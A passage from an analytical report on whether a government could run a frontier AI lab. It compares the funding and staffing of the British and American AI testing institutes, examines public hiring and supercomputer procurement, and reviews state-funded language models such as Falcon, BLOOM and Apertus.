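Britain's AI institute, founded in 2023, and its American equivalent provide some evidence about what researchers will accept. The Biden administration created the American body as the AI Safety Institute, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since the autumn of 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both bodies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and both depend on companies to grant access voluntarily.

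They differ most obviously in funding. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) says the British institute has almost six times the funding. This ratio is lower because Transformer adds half of a $10 million government loan, spread over two years, to the American figure. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British budget at about £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million. In October the British government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American centre's yearly budget would cover Anthropic's personnel costs for about 13 hours.

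Both bodies have nevertheless recruited well. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The American centre is small, but Transformer reports that it is widely credited with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Neither body pays nearly as much as a frontier lab. At the exchange rate of late 2026, the British institute's top advertised rate is worth about $193,000, almost exactly the ordinary American ceiling. On pay alone, the two should have done about equally well.

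OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This is an imperfect measure of their research, because companies choose what to publish and the American staff may have reported findings privately. Transformer's sources say the centre continued to test models. But in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Researchers who care what their peers think of them lose much of their reward when outsiders cannot read their work.

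The American centre also kept losing its leaders. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce Department office overseeing the centre, became acting director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to suit the industry, though others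 think that being closer to the president could bring it money and attention.

A vacant director's post does not by itself explain the difference. The British institute's work continued after a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. The British institute has also been through a change of government. A Conservative prime minister set it up, and the Labour government elected in July 2024 gave it £240 million in 2025. The American centre has been through one change of president, and the government has changed its mind several times under the second.

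Two cases are too few to separate the effects of money, leadership and politics, which all favoured Britain. London may also be an easier place to recruit than Washington, since a researcher who wants to live in Britain has fewer frontier labs to choose from. But low pay does not seem to be the decisive obstacle, since both governments found good researchers.

Officials in Washington still see pay as a difficulty. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that people who can test models could easily earn more elsewhere, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. OpenAI has offered $555,000 a year plus shares for a head of preparedness, a job that covers much the same risks. Kratsios wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", a few years of public service before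 they return to industry, but he did not propose to match such offers. Representative Jay Obernolte, who is trying to write the centre into law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year than the $20 million in his bill.

Tours of duty suit testing models better than research on training them. Someone who spends two years writing difficult tests can leave them behind for others to use. Much of the knowledge in a training programme builds up in people's heads over several generations of models, so the programme would lose more each time a tour ended.

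### Recruiting ordinary technologists

The US government has also tried to rebuild its broader technical workforce, which is closer to the staff that HealthCare.gov lacked. In December 2025, the Office of Personnel Management, the federal human-resources agency, launched the Tech Force to place about 1,000 mostly young technologists in agencies for two years.

OPM found plenty of suitable candidates for Tech Force. By mid-April it had sent agencies the names of more than 700 people it had already vetted, most of them software engineers and data scientists, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. The Treasury's chief information officer, who was trying to recruit from the group, thought it was probably the best group of technical people the government had ever assembled.

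It took much longer for them to start work. FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* reported that agencies had hired about 200 people by May, but only about 10 had started. That number rose to about 60 in June and about 500 by the middle of November, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that onboarding is slow even when the candidates are ready. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's programme for approving cloud services, wrote that the legal preference for military veterans made hiring difficult. His agency then placed him on temporary leave.

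Anthropic grew by about 200 people a month on average between the end of 2024 and September 2026. The Tech Force took eleven months to place 500 people. A lab that hired at the Tech Force's speed would be short of engineers for most of a model's life, even if it paid generous salaries.

The scheme also had to fill a shortage that the same administration had created. Since President Trump returned to office, the government has lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles, about 33 for every Tech Force engineer at work in November. The administration closed 18F, a team that built software for other agencies, and turned the US Digital Service, which grew out of the rescue of HealthCare.gov, into the US DOGE Service. An older scheme for early-career technologists, the US Digital Corps, had its largest graduating class in July 2026. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said at the ceremony that the government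 "has starved for talent", according to Robles (2026), in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*.

One part of the Tech Force could help a public lab directly. OPM borrows managers, who take unpaid leave from their companies and keep their unvested shares. The Justice Department approved the arrangement, and in May about 15 people were waiting for a place. It partly solves the problem of shares, since a borrowed researcher would not have to give up years of stock to work for the state. But the researcher would still have a stake in a company that the lab competed with, or that a testing body was supposed to judge. A government that removed a director partly because of his former employer might not trust such people for long.

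### Pay, hiring rules or politics

Each of these obstacles affects a different group. For ordinary engineers, hiring rules were a bigger obstacle than pay. The Tech Force had hundreds of suitable people willing to work for government salaries but took most of a year to hire them. Congress or OPM could fix much of this, and the delays are weak evidence about whether a state can do research.

In the United States, politics has been the main problem for researchers who test models. The American centre attracted respected people on ordinary pay, then lost a director within days and its right to publish within months. These losses relate most closely to Lockwood's second and third conditions, a compelling mission and a culture that supports high performers. A mission is compelling only if staff believe the work will continue, and such a culture does not last when the White House removes high performers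 because of where they used to work. As with Direct File, the cancelled tax service, the government had skilled people and lost much of their value through a political decision.

Pay probably matters more than anything else on the list to the people who direct frontier training, because no government has offered them enough to learn what else they want. The worked comparison suggests a pay gap of ten times or more. Britain succeeded with much lower pay, but for a different kind of job.

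A state's ability to test models is a limited guide to whether it could train them. A testing institute can use models that companies have already trained, so it does not need billions of dollars' worth of chips. Its staff must know how to design hard tasks, get past a model's safeguards and judge whether an experiment is sound. Those skills are common enough in universities and security firms for a government to teach them to new recruits. But a few companies hold almost all the knowledge of how to make a training run on tens of thousands of chips succeed, and Krueger told the Canadian committee that these companies have largely stopped publishing their research. A public lab could not learn this from published papers, so it would have to hire people who already knew it.

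Testing bodies and public labs would also appeal to people with different motives. A researcher who is worried about AI may accept a large pay cut to check what companies are building, but be much less willing to accept one to build another model in the same race. A scientist who mainly wants to train larger models has little reason to join a public testing body but might join a public lab with enough compute. University researchers have few chances to work at that scale, so a state-run lab could attract some of them more easily than a testing institute could.

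The British institute shows that a government can hire skilled AI researchers, give them enough freedom to find things that companies missed, and keep the work going after an election. A state would also have to meet these conditions to run a lab, and the United States recently failed to meet two of them at a body with a tiny budget and a much easier task. But the institute's annual budget would employ about 28 people at the average cost of OpenAI's London staff. Whether several hundred researchers who have already trained frontier models would work for a state depends mostly on how much more than the institute's budget it would spend on their pay, and on whether they expected the next government to honour their contracts.

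## Buying compute and writing code

Researchers are expensive, but a frontier lab spends much less on them than on the chips they use. The clearest evidence is in the papers Anthropic filed in autumn 2026 for its stock-market listing. From January to September the company earned $33.2 billion and spent about $34.5 billion on its operations, based on the results in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Hale puts personnel costs for those nine months at $4.8 billion. Compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which makes them about $18.8 billion.

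| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | about $18.8 billion | 54% |
| Personnel, including shares | $4.8 billion | 14% |
| Everything else, such as marketing and fees to sales partners | about $10.9 billion | 32% |

Accounting rules make Anthropic's staff look cheaper than they are. Some of their shares pay out only once the company lists, so by the end of June Anthropic had recorded no cost for them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that a listing on that date would have added $2.9 billion at once. Even with that included, personnel would cost about two-fifths as much as compute. OpenAI seems to divide its spending similarly. Its 2025 accounts, made public by the press, show costs of $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier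 of compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### Where the compute goes

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% served paying customers, and up to another 7% served free users. The remaining two-thirds or more went on training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. OpenAI, by contrast, split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, according to estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry.

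AI companies spend most of their research compute on experiments and other work besides the final training runs of the models they release. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from the number of calculations it needed, the share of the chips' top speed that such runs usually reach, and the rental price of a chip.

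The margins of error are wide, and one uncertain estimate for a video model makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total. But if the same range held for Anthropic, its final runs in the first half of 2026 would have cost roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion out of at least $5.9 billion. A government that budgeted for a training run but not for the experiments would therefore have a small fraction of the money it needed.

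A lab that follows the leaders may need fewer experiments because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. This would help a state that was content to stay some months behind, which Schneier and Sanders would accept. MiniMax's higher share fits this theory but Z.ai's share does not, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

### A different kind of purchase

Most of the money in an IT programme goes to the people who write the software and fit it to older databases. Servers and licences are usually a small part of the bill. The Air Force bought its logistics software ready-made and still paid for years of adaptation. When such a programme goes wrong, the agency pays for more hours of work, as CMS did.

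Computing hardware, a lab's biggest purchase, is much easier to check than software. A buyer can count chips, time them on a standard test and refuse to pay for those that fail. This is some reason for optimism about a state-run lab, since the agencies that failed at software failed largely because they could not say what they wanted or tell whether they were getting it. The closest public record for this part of a lab's budget is Lockwood's preferred comparison, the government's supercomputers. Like a lab's computing clusters, they combine thousands of chips with fast networks, cooling and a great deal of power, and the government buys them from some of the same companies.

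### Frontier and Aurora

The Department of Energy wanted machines that could do a billion billion calculations a second, a speed called an exaflop. Its Exascale Computing Project began in 2016 and cost about $1.8 billion over seven years. Most of that paid for scientific software that could use such machines. The project also gave six chip and computer makers $258 million for research, on condition that they covered at least 40% of the total cost of that research. The national laboratories bought the machines under separate contracts. By its own account, the project met its goals within budget.

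Early plans called for the first exascale machine in 2023, but the department later moved the date up to 2021. In 2019, Oak Ridge ordered Frontier, a machine with AMD processors, from the computer maker Cray, which HPE soon bought. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, had ordered Aurora from Intel four years earlier.

| Machine | Ordered | Planned delivery | Announced price | Passed one exaflop | Opened to researchers |
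|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 2019 | 2021 | over $600 million | May 2022 | April 2023 |
| Aurora, first design | 2015 | 2018 | about $200 million | never built | never built |
| Aurora, second design | 2019 | 2021 | over $500 million | May 2024 | January 2025 |

Frontier was the first supercomputer to pass an exaflop in the public rankings. It was about a year behind the accelerated plan, though still a year ahead of the original one. Its makers assembled it during the pandemic, when components were scarce everywhere, and then spent months tracing faults in a machine so large that some part failed every few hours. No one seems to have been seriously to blame for the delay, and the price did not visibly rise, so Frontier counts in the government's favour.

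Aurora's first design depended on a chip that Intel cancelled in 2017. The department kept Intel as the supplier and had it redesign the machine to be more than five times as fast. The second design needed a new graphics processor, and in 2020 Intel admitted that the manufacturing process for it was about a year behind. The central processors were late too. Argonne installed the last of the hardware in June 2023 and opened the machine to scientists seven years later than first planned.

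Most of the fault was Intel's, but the same manufacturing trouble hurt its commercial products, so Intel was not neglecting a government customer. Intel took a charge of about $300 million on its federal business in 2021, which analysts connected with Aurora. The department paid more than twice the original price, but for a far larger machine, and the price per unit of planned speed fell by about half. The government's own mistake was to rely twice on an unbuilt chip from a single company and to raise the speed target in between.

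The Department of Energy had also protected itself by requiring Argonne and Oak Ridge to buy different designs. Aurora was supposed to be America's first exascale machine, but it was delayed, and Frontier became the first instead. Argonne also bought a smaller machine with Nvidia chips so that its scientists could prepare their software. Researchers lost years of access because of the delay, but the national programme continued.

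These projects can make the prospects for a public AI lab look worse than they should, because the laboratories were buying first-of-a-kind technology. Lockwood points out that a buyer has to choose between such technology, at prices that reflect the risk, and commodities at competitive prices. A new public lab could mostly buy chips already in production, as Britain did for Isambard-AI, a £225 million public machine in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia processors. The government announced it in September 2023, and it was fully open by July 2025. Still, companies at the frontier cannot always wait for proven hardware. Anthropic has ordered AMD processors that will first arrive in 2027, and a supplier's delay could hurt it much as Intel's hurt Argonne.

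### How the public record compares with private building

Isambard-AI's two years would be slow for a frontier lab, and the Frontier supercomputer took four years from order to full use. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. xAI said it built the first 100,000-chip stage of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, although it started with an empty factory and brought in gas turbines for power.

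The difference in scale is larger still. Frontier draws about 21 megawatts at full load. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total capacity at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 90 times as much, though that is spread over many sites and also used to serve its users. In his working notes on AI and government, Lockwood writes that 50 megawatts sounds big to the government but not to industry. He also thinks public machines will never catch up because their customers are less demanding. If Frontier opens six months late, some astrophysics research is delayed, whereas companies make or lose fortunes on lead times of months. That explains some of the slowness, and a state-run lab with impatient users might behave differently.

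Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, by the Financial Times' count after their first-quarter results. At that rate, they would spend the price of the Frontier supercomputer in a little over seven hours. This comparison overstates their AI spending, because the total also covers ordinary cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. A single lab is a fairer comparison. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by the Epoch researcher Josh You, puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would spend Frontier's price in five or six days. It would take nine days to spend the roughly $1 billion yearly budget of the Energy Department's scientific computing programme, which pays for the machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne.

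These comparisons show that the United States has chosen to spend little on public computing, but not that its agencies would waste a larger budget. The Frontier supercomputer is evidence that a public laboratory can competently buy a machine costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but nobody has tested whether one could competently spend tens of billions a year.

### Yearly budgets and the choice of sites

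An American agency starts preparing its budget request about 18 months before it receives the money. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold each year. If a public lab requested the amount Anthropic was spending at the time, and that growth continued, Anthropic would be spending eight times as much when the lab's money arrived. Growth at that rate cannot last long, but any lab that fixes its budget 18 months ahead has to guess how much spending will grow.

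Lockwood complains of unstable funding. He cites cuts of around 8% at the National Science Foundation, which he thinks drive away both staff and industrial partners. In *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, the American computer scientists Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) warn that a single purchase of chips, without continuing funds, would leave researchers with a resource that is "plentiful but obsolete". They also wrote that Congress had not fully authorised or funded either of the two national programmes for public AI computing then under way. These researchers would benefit from the money, but they say that the government neither can nor should compete with industry.

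Paying for compute would be another difficulty for a state lab. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from cloud companies, and a state could do the same and leave the construction to others. But the cheap way to rent is to commit for many years. Anthropic's agreement with Google obliges it to pay at least $121.3 billion by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that about $70 billion of the company's long-term commitments falls due within twelve months. American officials generally may not commit money that Congress has not yet provided, and an agency that could promise only one year at a time would pay more. When Anthropic ran short in the third quarter, it rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, at prices well above those in its long contracts. Rijo quotes the company as saying this was a main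 reason for its operating loss.

Congress can provide several years of funding in a single law, as it did with the CHIPS Act, which provided about $52 billion over five years. A nationalized lab with paying customers could also buy compute with its own revenue, if Congress let it keep the money. So yearly appropriations are a serious obstacle for a new lab that Congress treats as an ordinary agency, but a much smaller one for a public corporation with its own income.

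Site politics are harder to judge. Lockwood says industry can build wherever it finds space, power and cooling, while the government has to build where politics allows. The exascale machines went to laboratories that already had the buildings and expertise, but those laboratories also have strong supporters in Congress. A lab that needed a gigawatt would have to look beyond them, which would make the fights over jobs and power that Nighohossian predicts more likely. Private companies face such fights too. Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in 2025 after residents objected. But a company can then move to another county without needing approval from a committee whose members represent the first.

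### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department has been trying to get around both problems by using private money on public land. In July 2025 it offered companies four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for AI data centres and the power plants to run them. That November, President Trump ordered the department to start the Genesis Mission, which is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. The order gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to give a first demonstration on at least one scientific problem. It made the work subject to available funds but provided none.

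In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the mission's first parts, about three days of Anthropic's compute spending in autumn 2026. It also signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Anthropic. These were memoranda of understanding, which record an intention to cooperate but don't oblige a company to deliver a particular number of chips.

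The state pays for and controls the mission's older machines, which its laboratories ordered before the mission existed. These include Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, an exascale machine in California for nuclear weapons work. Partner companies are due to finance much of the newer capacity. At Oak Ridge, AMD, HPE and Oracle agreed to provide an AI cluster called Lux under a $1 billion partnership that also covers Discovery, a successor to Frontier due in 2028. At Argonne, Nvidia and Oracle agreed to build Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and later Solstice, with 100,000. The department supplies the site and power, the companies supply hardware and capital, and both use the machines.

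The partners planned to have Lux running early in 2026 and Equinox by the middle of the year. It is unclear how much of this capacity scientists were using by late 2026, and Aurora's delays are a good reason not to count a machine until it is open. If the partners meet their dates, the Energy Department will have obtained AI computing much faster than it obtained Frontier, by giving up sole control of the machines. That arrangement would not suit a government that wanted a frontier lab for secret military work or wanted independence from the big technology companies.

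Solstice is also the only one of these machines near the scale of a large private cluster. The mission aims to apply AI to physics, energy and biology, so its success would show that the state can supply researchers with compute. It would be much weaker evidence that the state could train a leading general model, although laboratories and universities have already trained smaller models on public supercomputers.

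### When AI writes the code

The website argument works only if a lab's success depends on its ability to produce software. This was more plausible before coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little help. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint. Google also reports that AI writes most of its new code, which its engineers then review.

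The companies reported these figures themselves, and Anthropic published its own while selling shares. A share of contributions is also a poor measure of work done, since an agent can write thousands of lines that nobody needed. If Anthropic's engineers had become 45 times as useful, the company would probably not have needed to expand its staff by about 170% in a year. Still, the figures are evidence that typing out code has become a minor part of a lab's work, leaving people to decide what to build and check whether it is right.

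When AI agents do engineers' work, the cost moves from salaries to the compute bill, where Anthropic already counts its internal use of Claude. A government's record in hiring and supervising programmers is therefore weaker evidence about a future lab than it would have been in 2020, and its record in buying computers is stronger evidence. But a new public lab would depend on its rivals for good agents, or on open models that might be weaker, whereas a government that took over an existing lab would get that lab's agents too.

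Agents could also improve public IT. Barnett Koven of Accenture Federal Services, a government contractor, said on the technology-policy podcast ChinaTalk that he once worked on software that sorted the roughly 3,000 cables a day that pass between the State Department and its embassies. The project took about six people six months, and he thinks two people could now do it as well or better in a few weeks.

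Koven doesn't expect this to carry over to everything an agency does. Models learn mostly from the public internet, while agencies work with sensitive records that were never on it. Someone still has to know where the data are, what is wrong with them and what each field means. Agencies are also cautious, sometimes rightly, because a leak or a court ruling against AI-made evidence can do lasting damage. Accenture sponsored the episode and sells this kind of help, so Koven has an interest in saying that agencies need it, but published investigations of older failures support him.

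Faster programming would not have settled the policy questions behind HealthCare.gov or described how the Air Force's logistics worked. An AI agent can turn a clear benefits rule into code in minutes, but it cannot decide what an ambiguous law means, and it may choose an interpretation without telling anyone. It can also convert an old payment program into a modern language, which might have saved the tax agency some money, but the agency would still have to prove that the new version pays the same people the same amounts.

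So agents may widen the gap between the two kinds of work. A lab can let them rewrite its code freely, while a benefits agency has to protect the people who depend on the old system. In the 2030s a government could have excellent computing and skilled researchers and still take years to replace its unemployment software.

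## What state-run machine learning labs have achieved

Hiring and purchasing are indirect evidence of what a state could do with a lab. Some governments have gone further and paid for language models of their own. Abu Dhabi, Beijing and Shanghai founded institutes that train them. France, Switzerland and Singapore supported models through universities, computing centres and research programmes. (The British and American testing institutes examine companies' models, so they don't belong here.)

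These efforts had much less money than the leading companies and different aims, so a simple ranking would be unfair. It helps to estimate how much compute went into each model's final training run:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads during training. For each token, the chips do about two calculations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the model. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count.

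### Abu Dhabi's Falcon

Abu Dhabi's government set up the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in 2020. In September 2023 TII released Falcon-180B, a 180-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), which has 14 authors, describes a training run of over 3.5 trillion tokens on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. By the standard formula, the run took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly 18% of the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

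TII's researchers called Falcon-180B, to their knowledge, one of the three best language models in the world, alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. They based this on standard tests of the raw model, before the further training that makes it an assistant, and left out Anthropic's Claude 2. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, the chat version of Falcon-180B ranked below Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. TII still could not match GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022, so it was at least a year behind. Falcon-180B was nonetheless a very good result for a three-year-old institute with such a small team.

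TII did not stay that close to the leading companies. Its main general models had 11 billion parameters in 2024 and 34 billion in 2025, while those companies kept building larger ones. In October 2026 it released a seven-billion-parameter model for Emirati Arabic, a speech transcriber and a program that reads Arabic documents, according to Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages*. The language model outscored every open-source model in a test of Emirati Arabic, but that claim does not cover the closed models of OpenAI or Google.

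The institute's chief AI researcher, Hakim Hacid, presents this as a strength. In *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, he says Falcon shows how to develop advanced AI without vast computing resources. It could equally be a retreat, since in 2023 TII was comparing itself with GPT-4.

The United Arab Emirates did not run out of money for AI. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on national AI programmes by two University of Surrey academics, cites reports that the country has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. The flagship project is a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus that depends on American chips and export permission. The state apparently decided that hosting other companies' computing was a better investment than competing with them through its own Falcon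 models.

### The Beijing and Shanghai institutes

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 with backing from the city government and the national science ministry. In June 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. This comparison overstates Wu Dao's relative scale, because the model used only a small part of its parameters for each token. BAAI reported record results on nine tests and appeared level with the frontier, but outsiders had little chance to check the results and could not confirm this. It never turned the full model into a widely used product.

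Some of the people who built Wu Dao then joined or founded private companies. Tang Jie, who led the project, co-founded the company now called Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, founded Moonshot in 2023. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 now leads the open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) in tests of hacking ability. It scores about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. BAAI itself moved into robotics, models that handle images and video, and tools that help search engines match texts.

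Shanghai's city government backed the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020. Its InternLM model of June 2023 had 104 billion parameters and was trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, so it took about 5% of GPT-4's estimated compute. Its developers reported that it beat ChatGPT on several sets of Chinese exam questions but was well behind GPT-4. Two years later the laboratory released Intern-S1, a model for scientific reasoning. It made Intern-S1 by taking Qwen3, a model from the private company Alibaba, and training it further on five trillion tokens, about half of them scientific. In early 2026 it released another scientific model, with about a trillion parameters.

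Unlike TII, the Shanghai laboratory still builds very large models, but by 2025 it was relying on a company for their underlying general ability.

### Open models on public machines

BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022, barely counts as the work of a state-run lab. Hundreds of volunteer researchers took part in BigScience, the project behind it, which the private company Hugging Face coordinated. The French state contributed 3.5 months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer it had paid for (*BLOOM*, 2022). The grant was worth about €3 million, and the run used 384 chips. Officials didn't choose the data or manage the researchers, so BLOOM is better evidence of how well a state can provide computing than of how well it can manage a lab.

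BigScience aimed to build an open model that worked in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as GPT-3, and took slightly more compute to train. But in a Stanford comparison of about 30 models in late 2022, BLOOM's average accuracy was below that of the original GPT-3, which was two years older. Most of the tests were in English, which made up less than a third of BLOOM's training data. BigScience broke up as planned when the work was done and left no successor of the same size. France's best-known AI developer is now Mistral, a private company.

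Switzerland's Apertus is a better test because the same public institutions provided the computer and the staff, and they intend to continue. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team of 17 people and 70 other contributors. The team wanted to publish everything, including the training data and code, to leave out material whose owners had told AI companies not to collect it, and to cover 1,811 languages. About 40% of the training text was not in English.

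The larger of the two Apertus models has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips. The team puts its training compute at 6.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, close to the 6.3 × 10²⁴ that the formula gives. In April 2024, Meta gave away a Llama 3 model with the same number of parameters, trained on about as many tokens, so Apertus was about 17 months behind Meta in size. It was much further behind the leaders. Outside estimates put the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released two months before Apertus, at around 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, or 75 times as much.

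The technical report is also a rare public account of how a state computing centre handled a large training run. Engineers traced slowdowns and crashes to a chip driver, the operating system and the storage system. Something failed every few hours, so they saved the model every 250 steps and kept spare machines ready. At full speed, 4,096 chips would need about 59 days to process 15 trillion tokens. The team thinks 90 days is realistic now that the system works, which means about a third of the time would go on interruptions and other overheads. Meta reported more than 90% effective training time for its largest Llama 3 model, on four times as many chips, though it may have counted differently. On this evidence the Swiss engineers were less efficient than Meta's, but they finished a long run on a new machine without the kind of collapse that HealthCare.gov suffered.

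Apertus has improved since, but its makers are adding features long after the leading companies did. IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reports that version 1.5, released in July 2026, added image and audio input, better support for outside tools, and reasoning, which means working through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's chatbot began accepting images in September 2023, 34 months before Apertus did, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, 22 months before Apertus 1.5.

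Apertus's results look better when judged against its own aims. Bilingual judges gave the new version 77.1 points out of 100 for translating German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, up from 51.8 for the first version, according to *Lia Rumantscha*, a Swiss trade-press report. Few companies would spend money on a language with some 60,000 speakers. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* reports that the canton of Ticino uses a specially trained version for its translations. Users had downloaded Apertus four million times by its first anniversary, but weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

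Apertus 2.0 is in training and due in 2027. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said it would be the largest model their own infrastructure could train, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. The project shares the Swiss machine's 10,752 chips with other sciences. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cluster of 100,000 chips as the standard unit at the frontier in 2026.

### Singapore's adapted models

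Singapore has mostly avoided training large models from scratch. In December 2023 the government announced S$70 million, then about US$52 million, for a national language-model programme. That sum is about half a day of Anthropic's compute spending in autumn 2026. AI Singapore, a public body, began by training small models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. The larger one had about seven billion parameters and was trained with roughly 0.2% of GPT-4's estimated compute.

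AI Singapore then switched to adapting models released by others, including Meta, Google and Alibaba, by training them further on text in the region's languages. It has also adapted Apertus. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of this method in the single-digit millions of dollars per model, which is why most countries with a national model choose it. An adapted model starts with most of the original's ability, so its distance from the frontier depends mainly on which company's model the lab began with. In 2025, Spain's Barcelona Supercomputing Center took the more expensive approach of training a model from scratch, using a public machine to train ALIA, which has 40 billion parameters.

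Schneier and Sanders give the examples of Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. All three have useful public labs, but none has tried to do what OpenAI or Anthropic does.

| Effort and best-known early model | Public support and people | Final-run compute | Standing at release | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII, Falcon-180B (2023) | Abu Dhabi government; 14 signed the paper | 18% of GPT-4's | Near PaLM-2-Large on its makers' tests, behind GPT-4 | Small models for Arabic, speech and documents |
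| BAAI, Wu Dao 2.0 (2021) | Beijing city and science ministry; about 100 researchers | Unclear | Record scores claimed, few outside checks | Robotics, images and video, search tools |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, InternLM (2023) | Shanghai city government | 5% of GPT-4's | Similar to ChatGPT on Chinese exams, behind GPT-4 | Very large models for science |
| BigScience, BLOOM (2022) | French compute worth about €3 million; hundreds of volunteers | 15% of PaLM's, Google's largest model at the time | Below GPT-3 on mostly English tests | Disbanded |
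| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus (2025) | Federal universities and computing centre; 17 core staff, 70 contributors | 1% of Grok 4's | Similar to open models of its size | Version 1.5 in use, 2.0 in training |
| AI Singapore, SEA-LION (2023) | Part of a S$70 million programme | 0.2% of GPT-4's | Not meant to compete | Adapts other developers' models |

The compute shares are rough estimates, since companies rarely publish their figures. Grok 4 is also a harsh comparison for Apertus, because xAI spent unusually heavily.

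### The share of notable models that governments make

Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 92%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's data. Universities produced one, companies and universities together produced five, and two fell under "other".

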